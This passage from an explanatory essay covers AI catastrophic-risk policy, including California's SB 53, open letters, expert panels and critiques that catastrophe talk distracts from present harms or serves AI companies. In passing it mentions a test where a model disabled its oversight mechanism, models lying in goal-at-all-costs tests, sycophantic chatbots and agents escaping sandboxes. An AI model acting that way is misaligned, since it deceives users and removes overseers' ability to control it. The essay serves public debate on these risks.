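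California might have passed a law even without the experts. The earlier bill, SB 1047, already included whistleblower protection, and leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so requiring them was an easy compromise. Governor Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024 also doesn't fit well with the law he signed in 2025, SB 53, which still leaves out the smaller models he had been worried about. SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to ZwillGen, and SB 1047 used the same threshold. Newsom may have cared more about the burden on companies than about which models the bill covered. If so, the experts helped most by describing lighter rules that he could defend after vetoing the heavier ones.

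The new law took effect fifteen months after the veto. That is quick for legislation, but at the recent rate of progress, the length of the tasks AI agents could complete roughly quadrupled in that time.

### What open letters do

Researchers who don't want to wait for a panel can write to the public directly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio. No leading developer paused, and no government forced one to. Elon Musk, who also signed, founded a new AI company that year.

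Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many academics. They could do so because, unlike the pause letter, it did not call for any specific action. The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" falls between the two, since its signatories asked for preparations but not a halt.

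Both 2023 texts probably changed what politicians were prepared to discuss. In 2022, a head of government who talked about AI catastrophe would have sounded eccentric. In April 2023, members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter with a letter that shared some of its concerns and called for a world summit on AI. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, read the extinction statement aloud in her annual address to the Parliament. In November, the governments at Bletchley Park acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm.

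The letters were not the only possible cause. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and millions of people had tried them and drawn their own conclusions. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed existential threats with the heads of three AI companies six days before the extinction statement appeared, so the statement can't have put the subject on his agenda. It may have made the subject easier to raise in public. Von der Leyen's speech is better evidence of influence, because she quoted the statement.

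To show that a letter changed policy, someone would have to find a measure proposed in the letter that a government adopted and would not have adopted otherwise. No government adopted the pause proposed in the pause letter, and the extinction statement proposed no measure at all. The statement may have had an indirect effect by helping to bring about the Bletchley summit, which led to Bengio's report, which the Californian experts used. But each of those steps had other causes, and a politician who wanted a summit could have found other reasons to hold one.

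Narrower letters give a slightly better test. Bommasani and colleagues cite two from 2024. In one, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for people who test AI models independently. In the other, current and former employees of AI companies asked for a right to warn the public about dangers. California protected whistleblowers but not testers, although the experts had recommended protecting both. Whistleblower protection already had a bill and a sponsor, which seems to have mattered more than the number of signatures.

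### Disagreement and unlikely outcomes

Panels tend to choose wording that every member can accept. The UN panel's July report represents a "broad consensus", though no member has to endorse every point. Suppose that 30 of 40 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the other ten put it at 1 in 10. All 40 can agree that a catastrophe "cannot be ruled out", but so could someone who put the chance at one in a billion. If the panel reports the median instead, it will give 1 in 10,000, although the average is about 1 in 40.

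The choice matters to a government that weighs costs against benefits. In the earlier example, a halt costing $10 trillion had to lower the risk by 1 in 800 to be worthwhile. That is impossible if the whole risk is 1 in 10,000, but if the risk is 1 in 40, the halt has to remove only a twentieth of it. Most importantly, the government cannot learn from either figure that a quarter of the experts see a completely different situation from the rest. A panel should therefore publish the spread of its members' views and explain what divides them.

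The IPCC's vocabulary would help only a little. It assigns fixed probability ranges to words, so "likely" means at least 66% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. This works well for rainfall, but "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1% and one in a million. For a disaster that could kill everyone, that difference determines whether an expensive precaution is worth taking.

A consensus report can also leave out an outcome because experts don't agree how to measure it. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the IPCC thought the science was too poor to put a number on it. The IPCC disclosed this, but a reader planning a sea wall could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. Officials could make the same mistake with AI. If a panel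 gives figures for fraud and job losses but none for loss of control, they may treat the missing figure as zero.

The two AI panels have dealt with this differently. Bengio and colleagues included scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition, some from the Forecasting Research Institute, while the UN panel's brief gives no probability and describes the conditions under which control could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the UN panel's approach. A description of conditions also lets officials ask, for example, whether a particular company's test environment would allow an agent to escape, but it can't help them decide how much to spend. For that they need at least a range of probabilities, with a plain warning about how little evidence supports it.

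The Californian experts found a good way to report disagreement in words. They wrote that some experts think AI-enabled attacks and loss of control are decades away, while others expect society-wide harm within months. They traced the dispute to different interpretations of what models can do, such as whether skill at scientific reasoning makes it much easier to build a weapon, so legislators who read this know which experiment to ask for next.

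Dissenting notes, which the rules for Bengio's report allow, keep a minority's warning in view when the majority may be wrong. The engineers who warned against the *Challenger* launch were not able to do this. Such notes can also be abused. Tobacco companies spent decades making a settled question look open, and a nominee with similar motives could use a note to do the same. A panel can guard against this by requiring dissenters to give their reasons and evidence, and by stating how many of its members agree with them.

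Careful drafting cannot restore a subject that a panel is barred from discussing. The General Assembly barred its AI panel from military matters, much as the organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off their agenda. The panel's members therefore left out autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of biology and chemistry as far as it concerns armed forces. The states that negotiated the resolution include those with the most advanced military AI, and they will have to judge its dangers from their own secret assessments.

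## Whether concern about catastrophe is misdirected

Some critics think the debate about AI catastrophe misleads officials by leaving out other subjects, as a panel can on a smaller scale. They make four claims, often together: that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already does, that it helps AI companies, that it comes from a narrow group of researchers with the same few funders, and that it blames machines for their makers' decisions. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, a company might profit from frightening its customers without drawing attention away from biased hiring software.

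All four claims concern where the worry comes from and how it affects public debate. They don't bear directly on how likely a catastrophe is, so all of them could be true even if the danger were real.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The best-known version of the objection is Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the June 2023 editorial that provoked Price's argument about low probabilities. The editorial argues that "doomsday talk" does harm by encouraging countries to race to build an all-powerful machine, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It adds that such talk lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

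The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* calls a focus on imagined long-term risks a disservice to people whom AI already affects. As an example of AI's present effects, it notes that a medium-sized data centre may use 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The Lords still thought that a catastrophe could not be ruled out.

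Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Price had already put this question to the editors in a reply, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). Brauner and Chan go a little further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), arguing that dealing with AI's present problems could help prevent extinction.

To investigate a program that rejects women's job applications, a government needs technical staff, a legal right to see the developer's records, protection for employees who speak up, and an office that collects complaints. These would also help it investigate an AI agent that had escaped from a sandbox. Most of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents agree on would similarly help with both kinds of problem.

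But the overlap is incomplete. Testing whether a model helps people make nerve gas takes chemists, and checking hiring software takes statisticians and employment lawyers, so money spent on one is not available for the other. Crowding out has been documented at least once. Bengio and colleagues dropped subjects such as bias and privacy from the 2026 edition of their report to concentrate on the most capable systems, though the UN panel covers many of them.

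### What the survey experiments measured

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction objection on members of the public in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments ran between February and June 2024 and had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

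One group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. All participants then rated harms and benefits. In the last experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely each was to happen within ten years, and how much it would matter.

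The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. They should have fallen if the distraction objection were right. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

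One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

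So a few alarming headlines probably don't make people care less about deepfakes or job losses, though the experiments can't show what happens after years of them. The experiments are also a poor guide to budgets and legislative time, because a participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, while a legislature that uses a day for one bill has a day less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make well-documented harms less visible.

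Researchers could test whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms by counting the hearings, grants and staff that a government devoted to those harms before and after it took up extinction. In 2025 California's legislature passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and SB 243, on the safety of companion chatbots. This is encouraging, but nobody can say what else the legislature might have passed if it had not taken up catastrophic risks.

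### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

The writer and AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio argues that when a company warns that its software might overpower humanity, it also tells investors that the software is extraordinarily powerful. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, calls warnings of existential risk "free advertising" for the industry.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, doubts that the warnings caused the boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and rapid development then made people worry. The *Nature* editorial's prediction that doomsday talk would weaken the case for regulation hasn't held up well either. Concern about catastrophe helped to produce California's law, and the companies' opponents in Washington now accuse them of wanting too much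 regulation, as a form of "regulatory capture". The editorial's argument about the race between countries was stronger, though governments would presumably want powerful AI for its military and economic uses even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Anthropic is the best test of whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing, because no other large developer has both warned and sold so much. In November 2026 it raised a record $81.3 billion from its first public sale of shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". This is weaker evidence of marketing than it looks, since American companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares and could be sued for omitting them. The company also told investors that its safety views could hurt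 its own business by bringing "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

Warnings are easy to issue, so Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of what it believes. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In it, the Center accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) lists the Center's three charges: that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

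*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Price signed, and so did Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had argued for rules that produce evidence. Other signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long criticised the ideas behind much existential-risk research. Some signatories have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company. It is also much easier for such different people to agree that a company is hypocritical than on what it should do instead.

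Ten days after the statement, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to that vision. Amodei had given a more specific answer in October, replying to an earlier critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. One was to delay the general release of its Mythos models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had the models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few organisations that defend against such attacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. He also listed the company's part in California's SB 53.

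It is hard to believe that Anthropic's warnings are only marketing, because four months without general sales is expensive. But Amodei chose the nine examples, and other decisions went the other way, including the decision to drop commitments to pause. Both sides could be right about legislation, since a company can support one bill and weaken another.

The company's incentives have also changed. According to NPR, each of the seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and the 5,300 employees together hold about $232 billion. A trust set up to protect the company's mission can appoint four of the seven directors, but the co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and win a majority vote of shareholders. At the share launch, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita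 expects investors to apply pressure whenever a safety decision hurts the share price.

Other companies have also moved away from earlier promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the November statement, so the index comes partly from a critic. Mistral, which ranked last in the index, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the grading penalises open models, and that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

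Some of the AI companies' fiercest critics are now the people most afraid of catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains that AI companies warn too little. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) recalls that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject. Evading that question would be odd if the warnings were simply good for business. Anthropic may well profit from its reputation for caution, but the movement that warns of catastrophe has become a commercial nuisance to it.

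### Who does the research and who pays for it

Researchers who worry about catastrophe have close ties to one another and to AI companies. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Much of the charitable money for research on catastrophic AI risk has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded work at both the Center for AI Safety and the Forecasting Research Institute, so a warning from one and a forecast from the other are less independent than they seem.

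AI researchers as a whole are also a narrow group. UN News cites the UN panel's finding that 88% of leading AI researchers are male. People in poorer countries may have different priorities from people in California. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* mentions the disinformation that Kenya suffered even before chatbots, and objects to wealthy countries "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

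But concern about extinction has spread well beyond that circle. In Grace and colleagues' survey, even AI researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5%. This counts against the idea that only a sect believes in the danger, though it doesn't make the 5% reliable.

Money and friendship can also bias people in the other direction. Casper and colleagues found that most computer science professors have received money from large technology companies or worked for them, and those companies have an obvious reason to prefer mild rules. Four of the UN panel's 40 experts work mainly for such companies. They might want to play down the danger or to exaggerate the power of their employers' products, and an outsider can't tell which from their job titles. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*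 that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence.

If someone benefits from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a heating company that wants to sell a family a new boiler tells them that their old one may explode. The old boiler may still be dangerous, and the family can ask another engineer to measure the pressure. Outsiders can likewise repeat a published test in which a model disabled its oversight mechanism, so it hardly matters who paid for the test. The source matters much more when an expert says that the chance of catastrophe is 20%, because nobody else can check the number and the listener has to rely on the expert's judgement. The charge of narrowness therefore weakens probability estimates most, and they were already the weakest evidence.

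Funding can also distort research without making any single result false. If a donor pays for ten studies of loss of control and none of hiring software, all ten may be correct, but an official who reads them will still get an unbalanced view of AI's risks. Governments can correct this by funding the missing studies, which is more useful than dismissing the ten.

### Machines and the people who build them

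Salvaggio's main complaint is about language. Officials may forget that people built an AI system if the definition of AI they read doesn't mention people. Salvaggio compares four influential definitions.

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People define them | People design the system to have it |
| OECD, 2023 | They are "explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in how much they have |
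| EU AI Act, 2024 | They are "explicit or implicit" | People design the system to have it |
| UN panel, 2026 | It doesn't mention objectives | Systems have varying degrees of it |

The UN panel describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", a picture Salvaggio calls "the system from nowhere". The panel wrote, for instance, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering their users. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened this habit by training their models on people's ratings, and that executives released the models anyway because their business depends on keeping users engaged. The panel also wrote almost nothing about the workers who label training data. Salvaggio wants the panel to follow the IPCC, which repeatedly names human activity as the cause of global warming in its reports.

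This is a fair criticism of the prose, and sycophancy is a good example, because a company that knows about it can decide not to release the model. But Salvaggio also writes that models lied because developers' prompts allowed for it, not because they had learned to. That fits the tests in which researchers told a model to reach its goal "at all costs", but not every case. In the experiment with the coin, the agent learned to go to a particular spot though nobody had asked it to, and in the break-ins of 2026, no human directed the individual steps. Engineers who assumed that somebody had designed such behaviour would look for the fault in the wrong place.

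A company can be responsible for behaviour it did not design, just as a brewery has to pay for the flooded street if its tank accidentally bursts. So far, the fear that machines will escape control has not freed their makers from responsibility. The EU's lawmakers accepted a definition that doesn't say whose objectives an AI system pursues, but they still placed duties on the companies that provide and use such systems. SB 53 and Amodei's proposed law also place their duties on developers. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that by November 2026, AI companies also faced lawsuits over loss of control.

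The UN panel also said more about people than Salvaggio's title suggests. Salvaggio quotes its finding that decisions about design and deployment are "the primary drivers of harm", and in its September brief the panel blamed neglected cybersecurity. The panel's wording might still influence countries that have no AI experts of their own and borrow its definition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that no one has tested whether lifelike descriptions of AI change policy.

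### Catastrophe built up from smaller harms

All four complaints tend to assume that a catastrophe, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control, would be quite separate from today's harms. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh calls such a takeover a decisive risk, because a single event settles humanity's fate, and contrasts it with an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms add up and weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. Researchers usually class these smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, as ethical or social.

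For example, years of deepfakes might leave people unable to tell whether an emergency broadcast is genuine. If AI had also put many people out of work, the government might be short of tax revenue and public support. A cyberattack that blacked out the country for a month would then do far more damage than it would today. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that present-day AI can magnify dangers that have other causes, as well as cause harm directly.

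Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of such an attack this century, and that the chance of never recovering from it is 1 in 1,000 for a healthy society and 1 in 100 for a weakened one. The risk of permanent collapse is then 1 in 10,000 for the healthy society and 1 in 1,000 for the weakened one, so a programme that kept society healthy would lower the risk by 9 in 10,000. If permanent collapse is as bad as extinction, that is about 70 times the reduction needed to justify spending $100 billion in the earlier example. A policy against present harms could therefore count as a precaution against catastrophe.

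This brings the two camps closer, but some disagreement remains. Sound institutions would be little help against a machine that could outwit everyone, so people who fear a takeover will still want sandboxes and limits on training. Kasirzadeh's account also includes only the present harms that could contribute to a catastrophe. A person who loses a job offer because of a faulty program has suffered an injustice whether or not it does, and *Nature*'s editors would rightly object if officials cared about such harms only because they might lead to disaster.

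Nobody has measured how much distrust or unemployment a society can take before it can no longer recover, so the 1 in 100 is as much a guess as any estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and plagues, which suggests that the threshold is high. However, researchers can already measure fraud, job losses and trust in the news, and can see whether they are getting worse together. A sudden takeover may come without any such gradual warning.
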